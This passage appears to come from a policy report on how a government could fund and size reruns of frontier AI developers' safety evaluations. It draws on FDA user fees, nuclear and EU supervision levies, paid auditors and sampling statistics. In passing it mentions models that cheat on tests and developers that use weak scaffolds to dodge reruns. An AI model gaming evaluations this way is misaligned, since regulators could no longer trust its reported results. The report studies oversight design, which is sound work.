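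Some of the FDA's smaller programmes already come closer to this. Makers of generic drugs pay an annual fee based on company size, which in fiscal 2027 is $1,927,291 for large firms, $770,916 for medium ones and $192,729 for small ones. Companies developing biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines, pay $10,000 a year for each product in development. A similar charge for AI models in training would bring in money before launch, when the regulator has to prepare its scaffolds and clear its staff. Fees in small programmes can be volatile, though. The facility fee for makers of over-the-counter drugs rose from $19,188 to $47,891 in a single year, according to RAPS.

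The FDA's schedule would transfer badly to AI evaluations. The FDA has months to review a drug, and often years of contact with the company before that, through the files on experimental drugs. It uses those files to forecast how many reviewers it will need. An AI regulator would have only weeks for a rerun, so it could hardly hire staff after an application arrived. It would need to keep enough staff for its busiest month, which is another reason to get most of the money from annual charges.

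The FDA charges for faster review in one case. It has awarded vouchers for developing treatments such as those for tropical diseases, and a company that holds one can use it to get a priority review for another drug. In fiscal 2026, the company pays an extra $1,962,472, the estimated difference in cost between priority and standard review. An AI developer might gladly pay that to launch a week earlier, but the regulator could offer the faster review only if it already had spare staff.

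Hiring testers with fee revenue also takes time. By the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer posts that the workload adjustment had paid for. The agency spent less than it collected that year, and its unspent balance rose from $297 million to $414 million. CAISI has had similar trouble hiring, and new funding alone would not fix that.

Fees would also leave CAISI dependent on Congress. The FDA may collect and spend drug fees only if Congress specifies the amount in a spending act, the agency's public funding stays above its 1997 level adjusted for inflation, and the FDA spends at least a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews ($287.6 million in fiscal 2025). The last two conditions stop Congress from replacing taxpayers' money with fees, but they can also strain other parts of the agency. *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*,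 an article in the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that FDA staff feared the House's 2026 spending bill would force the agency to cut work that fees don't pay for in order to reach the minimum for drug reviews.

### Do fees make the regulator dependent?

Critics of user fees worry that an agency paid by an industry will start to treat that industry as a customer. The FDA's drug programme has come to rely more on fees, which paid for 7% of it in 1993 and 78% in 2024 (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). For the FDA as a whole, money from Congress rose by about 2% between fiscal 2021 and 2026, while fee revenue rose by more than 30% (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Prices in the Washington area rose by 6.4% between 2022 and 2024 alone, so the public contribution shrank in real terms.

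The FDA generally doesn't earn more by approving more drugs. A company pays the application fee when it applies and doesn't get it back if the FDA rejects the drug, but it can usually resubmit the application without paying again. Approved products do pay program fees, but the FDA sets those fees to reach a fixed total, so more products lower the fee for each one without increasing the budget. An AI regulator could do the same by setting the total first and charging developers regardless of their evaluation results.

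User fees make the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates because the agency has to agree with them every five years on what they will pay and what it will do in return. If Congress doesn't renew the law in time, the agency loses the right to collect the fees. According to BIO, the FDA has prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as past expiry dates approached. The 2022 renewal didn't pass until late September. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea* reports that the agency then pleaded with companies to pay as soon as possible and used some of its reserves to keep going. An agency in that position very likely considers what the industry wants at least some of the time.

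The best-known evidence that the bargain affects decisions comes from research on the deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the FDA approved a disproportionate number of drugs in the last two months before their deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to have later safety problems, such as market withdrawals or new label warnings. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the link was not statistically significant after they corrected the data. Carpenter and his colleagues stood by their main conclusion.

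If the finding is right, the cause is the deadline, not the source of the money. A tax-funded regulator with a legal deadline of thirty working days would face the same pressure in the last week. It could reduce this pressure with a rule that pauses the deadline when a test environment breaks or a developer sends the wrong version, though developers would worry about open-ended delays.

Patient groups raise a broader complaint. At the public meeting that opened the current renewal in July 2025, Kaylin Bower, founder of a multiple sclerosis charity, said that provisions linked to the fee law, such as accelerated approval, may have lowered the standard of evidence. Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve some drugs on early evidence while studies continue. Her example was Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, which appeared to be linked to the deaths of two patients. Eglovitch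 writes that members of the review team had wanted to reject it and that Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, reportedly overruled them. The case doesn't show that fees were responsible, since one senior official seems to have made the decision.

The industry group BIO replies that fees "do not change any safety standards" and don't compel the FDA to take short cuts. BIO has an obvious interest in saying so, and its reply addresses formal rules but not informal pressure. The fees' record is a better defence. By 1996, four years after the law passed, review times had fallen to 15 months. Staff-years devoted to reviews rose from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,365 in 2002. Later renewals also let the agency spend fees on monitoring side effects after approval, and the one that began in fiscal 2008 set aside $225 million for this over five years. Before-and-after figures can't prove that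 the fees caused the whole improvement, and taxpayers could have paid for the same staff, but Congress had not provided that money when reviews were at their slowest.

For AI, it makes sense to compare fees with the present arrangement as well as with ideal public funding. Outside evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and developers, and they need developers' goodwill to get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that this creates implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize that access. A compulsory fee, set by a formula and combined with a legal right to access the model, would leave a regulator less dependent on developers than METR or AISI is now. The regulator would still be more exposed to industry pressure than the FDA because so few companies would pay the fee.

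### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, opened the 2025 meeting by saying he would like lower fees, to make it easier for small companies and academic inventors to apply, provided the programme still works well. The FDA and the industry then negotiated from November 2025 to May 2026. In June, BIO expected the draft commitment letter in late summer. The FDA must hold a public meeting on the draft and send the final letter to Congress by 15 January 2027, and Congress must pass the new law before 30 September.

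The slight fall in this year's fees is probably due more to the large reserves than to Makary's wishes. If the renewal fails or comes late, the FDA would have only a few months to sort things out, since its reserves covered about 11.5 weeks of operations at the end of fiscal 2025. An AI regulator on the same cycle would renegotiate its staff and methods only once every five years, and the time horizons that METR measures might double more than ten times in that period. A shorter cycle would give developers more chances to bargain. Congress could avoid this tradeoff by fixing the fee formula permanently and letting the regulator change its tests on its own.

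### Billing by the hour and levies by size

Congress requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. The commission bills applicants by the hour for staff time spent on their cases, and charges licence holders an annual fee to cover the rest. The hourly rate was $317 in fiscal 2024, and Congress has since lowered it to about half the normal rate for developers of advanced reactors. At $317 an hour, an eight-person team working for 31 days would cost an AI developer about $629,000, not including the cost of tokens.

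Hourly billing ties the fee to the work done. A developer would pay for the extra days if it handed over the wrong version or its model cheated in the tests. But the developer can't know the bill in advance and may dispute it, and a regulator that bills for time has little financial reason to work faster. Hourly fees also bring in nothing between launches, when an AI regulator would build most of its tests, so it would need an annual fee too, like the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges.

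Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. It divides the cost roughly by number of users, and the fee can't exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income. The first round raised about €45 million. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The court held that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule, rather than in those individual decisions. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could fix the mistake.

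That scheme would cause two problems for AI. Because the cap depends on profit, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, and the others must cover its share. AI developers can spend enormous sums while reporting losses, so a cap based on revenue or computing would be safer. The number of users is also a poor measure of the work involved, because a dangerous model with only a few vetted users, such as Mythos Preview, may need more testing than a popular chatbot.

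New York may be the first US state to charge frontier developers for their supervision. Its Department of Financial Services already bills banks and insurers for the cost of overseeing them. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, creates an AI office inside the department and appears to let the office recover its operating costs from large developers in the same way. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the size of the charges is still unknown. The office will mainly receive reports and disclosures from developers, which takes far fewer people than rerunning tests. But once the state has a working system for charging developers, it could raise the charge to pay for testing.

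### Auditors that developers pay

Illinois's 2026 law and the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 both rely on outside auditors paid by the developers. This costs the government almost nothing, and auditing capacity can grow with demand. The weakness is that the developer chooses who checks its work. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, auditing can turn into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. This can happen without corruption if an auditor expects to lose next year's contract over a strict report.

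Unlike a company choosing a private auditor, a drug company can't take its application and fee to a more lenient reviewer. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to get a similar effect with private auditors. A regulator could run a pool that collects the money and pays the auditors, or an industry body could collect a levy from all developers. Large business customers or insurers could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could greatly expand AI auditing, but they don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence about which works.

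The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in an experiment published in 2013. For a random half of the plants in the study, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other teams to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

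The experiment changed the payment, the assignment and the checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. AI tests would also be harder to score than smokestack readings. Still, the design suggests a cheap role for a public tester. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, assign the auditors itself, and have its own staff rerun only a sample of their tests. The sample would have to be unpredictable, since an auditor that knew which tests the regulator would repeat could be careful with only those.

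An insurer that has to pay for a disaster wants an accurate estimate of the risk, so it is a better client for an auditor than a developer is. But paying for audits through insurers works only if they cover AI risks, and some have been asking regulators for permission to exclude those risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly, and to require developers that sell to the government to carry explicit cover for AI-related risks.

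## Estimating the bill for full and partial reproduction

Before a government can set a fee or ask a legislature for money, it needs to know roughly what a year of reruns would cost. Several people have published cost estimates for AI testing in general, but none of them estimated the cost of rerunning developers' tests.

### Published estimates

In a May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Epoch AI's Ben Cottier put the cost of evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and on time at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". He gave no breakdown, but he was discussing models that score higher when testers spend more on running them, so he probably meant only computing costs, not staff, test building or human trials.

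The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost the US government. Its *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) covers a House bill that would have authorised $10 million for an AI centre at NIST, but CBO didn't estimate how or when NIST would spend the money. CBO also didn't estimate spending for three Senate bills from the same year on AI testing or evaluation guidelines. A fourth Senate bill would have required some AI developers to certify compliance with new testing standards. CBO couldn't tell whether this would cost the private sector more than $200 million, because nobody had written the standards yet.

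The Congressional Budget Office did price two narrower bills. For one on AI security incidents, it expected NIST to need three people at $250,000 a year each (Congressional Budget Office, 2024). For the other, it allowed for one person at $270,000 to write voluntary guidelines (Congressional Budget Office, 2024). These figures don't cover reruns, but they are useful for pricing federal staff.

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI to get more money. It estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its job, and $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan that relates to tracking advanced AI. The larger sum includes $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, and $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. IFP assumes about $350,000 per technical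 employee including overhead, so the first amount would pay for about 39 people and the second for about 70. It sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, or about $5.7 million a year.

IFP consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing figures with AISI's. Two of its choices probably bias its cost estimate downward. It assumes tests can run for many years before they need major updates, but models surpassed the top of METR's suite in 99 days. Its published breakdown also has no line for human trials.

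Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft he released in June 2026, would have authorised that amount for fiscal 2027 to 2029. Under the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI would certify private auditors, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire them, so the $100 million does not indicate what public reruns would cost. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a House rule that keeps new bills from giving the centre more than $20 million. Sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

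### Fourteen assumptions

An estimate for reruns starts with the number of releases. McFadyen and colleagues list 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026, but they include only models they had data on. Six of the 12 came out in or after December 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 and versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. If each Fable and Mythos pair counts as one model, the two companies released at least 17 models in the 12 months to November 2026. Adding one flagship each from Google, Meta and xAI would bring the total to 20.

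The estimate has three levels:

1. The regulator reruns the developer's automated tests with the developer's setup.
2. It also does its own elicitation, with new scaffolds and larger token budgets for some of the tasks the model failed.
3. It also runs human trials and pays for expert baselines.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 12 | 20 | 30 | The count above |
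| **Level 1** | | | | |
| Tasks | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | AISI's cyber suite has 71 tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues ran 398 |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 5 | 10 | Published cyber tests |
| Configurations | 1 | 2 | 2 | With and without safeguards |
| Compute per attempt | $2 | $16 | $57 | The agent leaderboard; AISI's average at Fable 5.2's prices; 50 million tokens with caching |
| Staff-days per model | 80 | 256 | 552 | 8 people for 10 days, 16 for 16 or 24 for 23 |
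| Cost of a staff-day | $1,000 | $1,400 | $2,600 | Congressional Budget Office, IFP and NIST, at 250 days a year |
| Permanent engineers | 2 | 5 | 10 | Guess |
| **Level 2** | | | | |
| Tasks retried with a larger budget | 20 | 100 | 200 | Guess |
| Compute per retried attempt | $57 | $285 | $1,140 | 50 million, 250 million or 1 billion tokens |
| Extra staff-days per model | 24 | 120 | 400 | METR's scaffold work in three fields, then guesses |
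| Permanent engineers in total | 5 | 15 | 40 | Guess |
| **Level 3** | | | | |
| Written trials and red-teaming per model | $100,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 | Advertised pay, plus grading |
| Laboratory trials and baselines per year | $0.5m | $2.5m | $10m | From one small trial every two years to two 700-person trials a year |

The permanent engineers build, repair and secure test environments between launches. The staff-days per model come from the earlier schedule of 15 to 31 working days, minus the time for adapting scaffolds, which is counted under level 2. The high estimate for the price of a staff-day comes from dividing NIST's whole requested increase for CAISI by the person-years it would add. That increase also covers contracts and equipment, so the high case probably counts some computing twice.

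### The bill at each level

For level 1, the middle compute cost for one model is 400 × 5 × 2 × $16, or $64,000, and 256 staff-days cost $358,000. The total is about $420,000. Calculating the other cases in the same way gives:

| Level | Per model: low | Middle | High | Per year: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer's setup | $81,000 | $420,000 | $2.6m | $1.5m | $10m | $84m |
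| 2. Plus the regulator's elicitation | $108,000 | $730,000 | $5.9m | $2.5m | $20m | $203m |
| 3. Plus human trials | $208,000 | $980,000 | $6.3m | $4.2m | $27m | $225m |

The yearly figures include the permanent engineers and, at level 3, the laboratory trials and baselines. The low and high columns are outer limits, because the 14 guesses are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. The middle column could still easily be wrong by a factor of two.

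Elicitation roughly doubles the yearly bill, and human trials add a bit more than a third to it. At level 3, compute accounts for about $4.1 million of the $27 million, and nearly all the rest is spent on people. That compute figure is not far from IFP's $5.7 million and fits Cottier's "millions".

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the level 3 estimate, keeping the others at their middle values, to show which one affects the estimate most.

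| Assumption changed | Yearly bill at its low value | Yearly bill at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a staff-day | $23m | $41m |
| Releases a year | $20m | $37m |
| Staff-days per model, level 1 | $22m | $36m |
| Permanent engineers | $24m | $36m |
| Compute per retried attempt | $25m | $36m |
| Extra staff-days, level 2 | $25m | $35m |

The price of staff time affects the total most, slightly more than the number of releases does. The higher staff price may be the realistic one. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that government has particular trouble recruiting testing experts because they could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports.

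No single compute assumption moves the bill as much, but their effects multiply. If all of them took their high values and everything else stayed at its middle value, the bill would be about $92 million. A regulator that gets free tokens from developers would avoid this risk, and its middle estimate would fall to about $23 million.

The estimate also assumes that testing work arrives evenly through the year. In the middle case, the regulator needs 30 testers and 15 permanent engineers. The three launches of September 2026 would have needed 1,128 staff-days, or about 36 people for 31 consecutive working days, so the engineers would have had to stop building tests to help.

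A legal deadline would make this a bigger problem. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill introduced on 10 November 2026 that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. With 20 releases a year, the agency would have an average of 1.6 to 3.3 reviews open at a time, and more after a cluster of launches. Developers could deploy their models if the government missed the deadline, so if the budget covered only an average month, some models would be released untested.

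### Compared with existing budgets

The middle estimate for level 3 is nearly three times CAISI's 2026 allocation of up to $10 million. IFP puts CAISI's current funding at about $15 million because it also counts part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The level 3 estimate almost equals the $27 million that NIST requested for 2027, so paying it would leave CAISI nothing for research and standards. The $20 million House ceiling would just cover level 2, again with nothing left for research and standards. AISI could pay for level 3 from its budget of about $86 million by giving up roughly a third of its other work.

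If a regulator charged the FDA's fiscal 2027 drug application fee for each of 20 releases, it would collect about $92 million. That is more than three times the middle bill for level 3, which is about $1.4 million per release including a share of yearly costs. The $92 million would cover the high case for level 1, but less than half of the high case for levels 2 and 3.

### What a sample can prove

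A regulator that can't afford to check everything can check a random sample. If a share *q* of the developer's reported task results is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tasks include at least one wrong result is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If 10% of the results are wrong, checking 22 tasks gives the regulator a 90% chance of finding at least one error. For the same chance, the regulator needs 45 tasks if 5% are wrong and 230 if 1% are wrong. Checking 22 tasks works almost as well for a suite of 1,800 as for a suite of 200.

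This calculation assumes that the checker can recognise a wrong result. Someone reading the transcript can do that, for example when the scoring software accepted a plainly wrong answer. A rerun is less conclusive, because a model may fail a task it solved before even if the original result was correct. Small random samples therefore suit reanalysis much better than reruns. Reading 22 transcripts at an assumed two hours each takes 5.5 staff-days and costs about $7,700.

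Checking a score with reruns takes many more attempts. If the developer's score is treated as exact, the number of independent runs needed to detect a gap *δ* from a success rate *p* is about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where 7.85 is the constant for a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a 10-point gap near 50%, *n* is about 200. Usually the developer's score comes from a limited number of runs as well, and then each side needs about 400. Halving the gap quadruples the number, so a 5-point gap takes about 1,600 runs a side.

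Running 400 attempts costs $6,400 at $16 each, which any regulator can afford. At $1,140 each, the total is $456,000, more than the middle estimate for all of level 1 for one model.

The formula often overstates the number of runs needed because it treats every run as equally uncertain. In practice, a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others never. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents that passed about 60% of tasks in a single run passed only 25% when they had to succeed in all eight runs. If each task had had the same 60% chance, only 1.7% would have passed all eight. Many of the tasks must therefore be nearly certain successes, which add almost no noise to a rerun of the same suite. If half of a suite's tasks always give the same result and the model solves the rest half the time, about 100 runs can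 replace the 200, as long as the regulator runs every task equally often. A regulator that reruns only some of the tasks loses this advantage unless the developer reports its results task by task.

Failures are harder to check. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is still 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). At that rate, the model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in an attacker's next ten tries. The regulator needs 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. At 50 million tokens per attempt, 59 attempts cost about $3,400 per task, or $239,000 for a suite of 71 tasks. Most published tests use three to ten attempts, which is too few to show that a model almost never succeeds.

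### Shorter tests

Researchers have found that some benchmarks give similar results with far fewer questions. According to the same article on compute costs, Perlitz and colleagues cut the compute for HELM, a large collection of question sets, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. Another team cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated models' scores on the full test to within about 2%.

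Agent tests shrink much less. Ndzomga's filter for tasks of medium difficulty cuts their cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. No general method shrinks tests in which a model trains other models, so testers can only make them cheaper by measuring less. OpenAI built a version of PaperBench that grades an agent's code without running it. This cuts the cost of one evaluation from $9,500 to about $4,200, but the evaluation no longer shows whether the code works.

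Most of these cost-saving methods preserve only the ranking of models, which isn't enough to check a danger threshold. Ndzomga's filter also removes every task that no earlier agent could do, and those are the tasks that would reveal a new ability.

The MMLU result is more helpful because it estimates a score as well as a rank. A regulator could shorten question sets, such as tests of biological knowledge, as long as it first checked the short versions on a strong model. This would save little, though, because question sets are already the cheapest part of the bill.

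### Cheaper designs

The table shows the cost of four partial designs under the middle assumptions, with 20 releases a year. The yearly cost includes the permanent engineers each design would need.

| Design | What the regulator does for each model | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Observed runs | Sends four people to watch the developer's tests for ten days | $1.1m |
| Random spot checks | Reads 22 transcripts and reruns 40 random tasks five times each | $4.2m |
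| Reruns of deciding results | Runs 20 tasks 59 times each, with its own elicitation | $12m |
| Shared full reruns | Does all of level 3 together with two other institutes | $11m each |

Observed runs cost regulators little because the developer would run the tests anyway and pays for the compute. Observers can confirm which version of the model the developer tested, whether it counted every attempt, and whether anyone changed the scoring after seeing the results. They can't show that a better scaffold would have raised the score. Because the developer knows they are watching, they also learn little about how it behaves otherwise. It helps if they choose at random which tests to attend.

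Random spot checks cost about $123,000 per model, of which only $3,200 is compute. Rerunning a tenth of the tasks saves less than nine-tenths of the money, because staff still have to check the access, set up the environments and read the results. With 200 runs, a regulator could reliably detect a gap of 10 points if the developer's score were exact, or about 14 points if the developer had also made 200 runs on those tasks. Spot checks could therefore catch a badly wrong score, but they couldn't reliably catch a slightly inflated one.

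The regulator could randomly select models as well as tasks. If it fully reran one release in four, chosen by lot, level 3 would cost about $13 million a year instead of $27 million. A developer that misreported four releases in a row would have a 68% chance of having at least one of them rerun. This would deter dishonest developers, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that wasn't selected. It also wouldn't help much with honest mistakes, since developers can't be deterred from mistakes they don't know they're making.

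Regulators could rerun only the results where an error would change the release decision. For many models, these might be a handful of tests on which the model scored just below a danger threshold. A result far above the threshold needs no checking, since the developer has already acknowledged that the model has the ability. A result far below it may need none either, provided the developer's data show that the success rate had stopped rising by the token limit. With 59 attempts per task at $57 each, compute comes to about $67,000 per model, and 200 staff-days bring the total to about $350,000.

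Picking those results is difficult because developers write their own thresholds and decide which tests count towards them. A developer could also choose easy tasks or a weak scaffold, so that a dangerous model scored far below the threshold and was never selected for a rerun. To guard against this, the regulator needs at least some transcripts and token counts from every test, which is one reason to combine this design with cheap spot checks. The two together would cost roughly $15 million a year because they can share engineers.

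Sharing works best for costs that don't depend on who runs the test. The article on compute costs objects that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same evaluation. It claims, without giving a calculation, that using each expensive result twice would save more money than every method of shortening tests combined. The $11 million in the table is one third of level 3's cost after adding an assumed 20% for coordination.

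If the institutes share one rerun, a faulty environment or a wrong scoring rule would mislead all three governments, whereas separate reruns might expose the error. The institutes could instead divide the work by field, with one taking cyber and another biology. Each would then need fewer specialists but would have to rely on the others' results.

### The bill in two years

The future bill depends on which of two price trends applies. Gundlach and colleagues report that the price for a fixed score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the price for the best-scoring models rises by a factor of 3 to 18. The table applies each trend to the $4.1 million of compute in the middle case for level 3 and holds everything else at today's $23.3 million.

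| Compute price over two years | Compute | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $4.1m | $27m |
| Falls 10 times a year | $0.04m | $23m |
| Falls 5 times a year | $0.2m | $23m |
| Rises 3 times a year | $37m | $60m |
| Rises 18 times a year | $1.3bn | $1.4bn |

No government would pay the last figure, which rests on little evidence, but it shows that a regulator can't promise to keep up with frontier evaluations whatever they cost. Even the slowest rise would make compute the largest item in the bill.

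The same regulator would probably face both trends. Checks on tasks that models already pass would get cheaper each year, but testing for thresholds that no model has crossed would keep requiring larger token budgets. A fixed dollar limit per attempt would stop that increase.

Other costs will rise too. At 5% a year, the inflation rate the FDA used for its 2026 fees, the $23.3 million becomes about $25.7 million in two years. The cost of human baselines could grow much faster. Measuring skilled people on thirty 16-hour tasks costs about $346,000 today. If the length of task that models can complete keeps growing sevenfold a year, thirty tasks at the new limit would cost about $17 million in two years.

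Cottier's talk gives a reason to pay for the expensive tests anyway. Capabilities that only costly runs can reveal today soon become cheap, so a test with a very large budget gives early warning of what many people will be able to do later. An attempt that uses a billion tokens costs about $1,140 now. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates of price decline, the same performance would cost $114 to $228 in a year and $11 to $46 in two.
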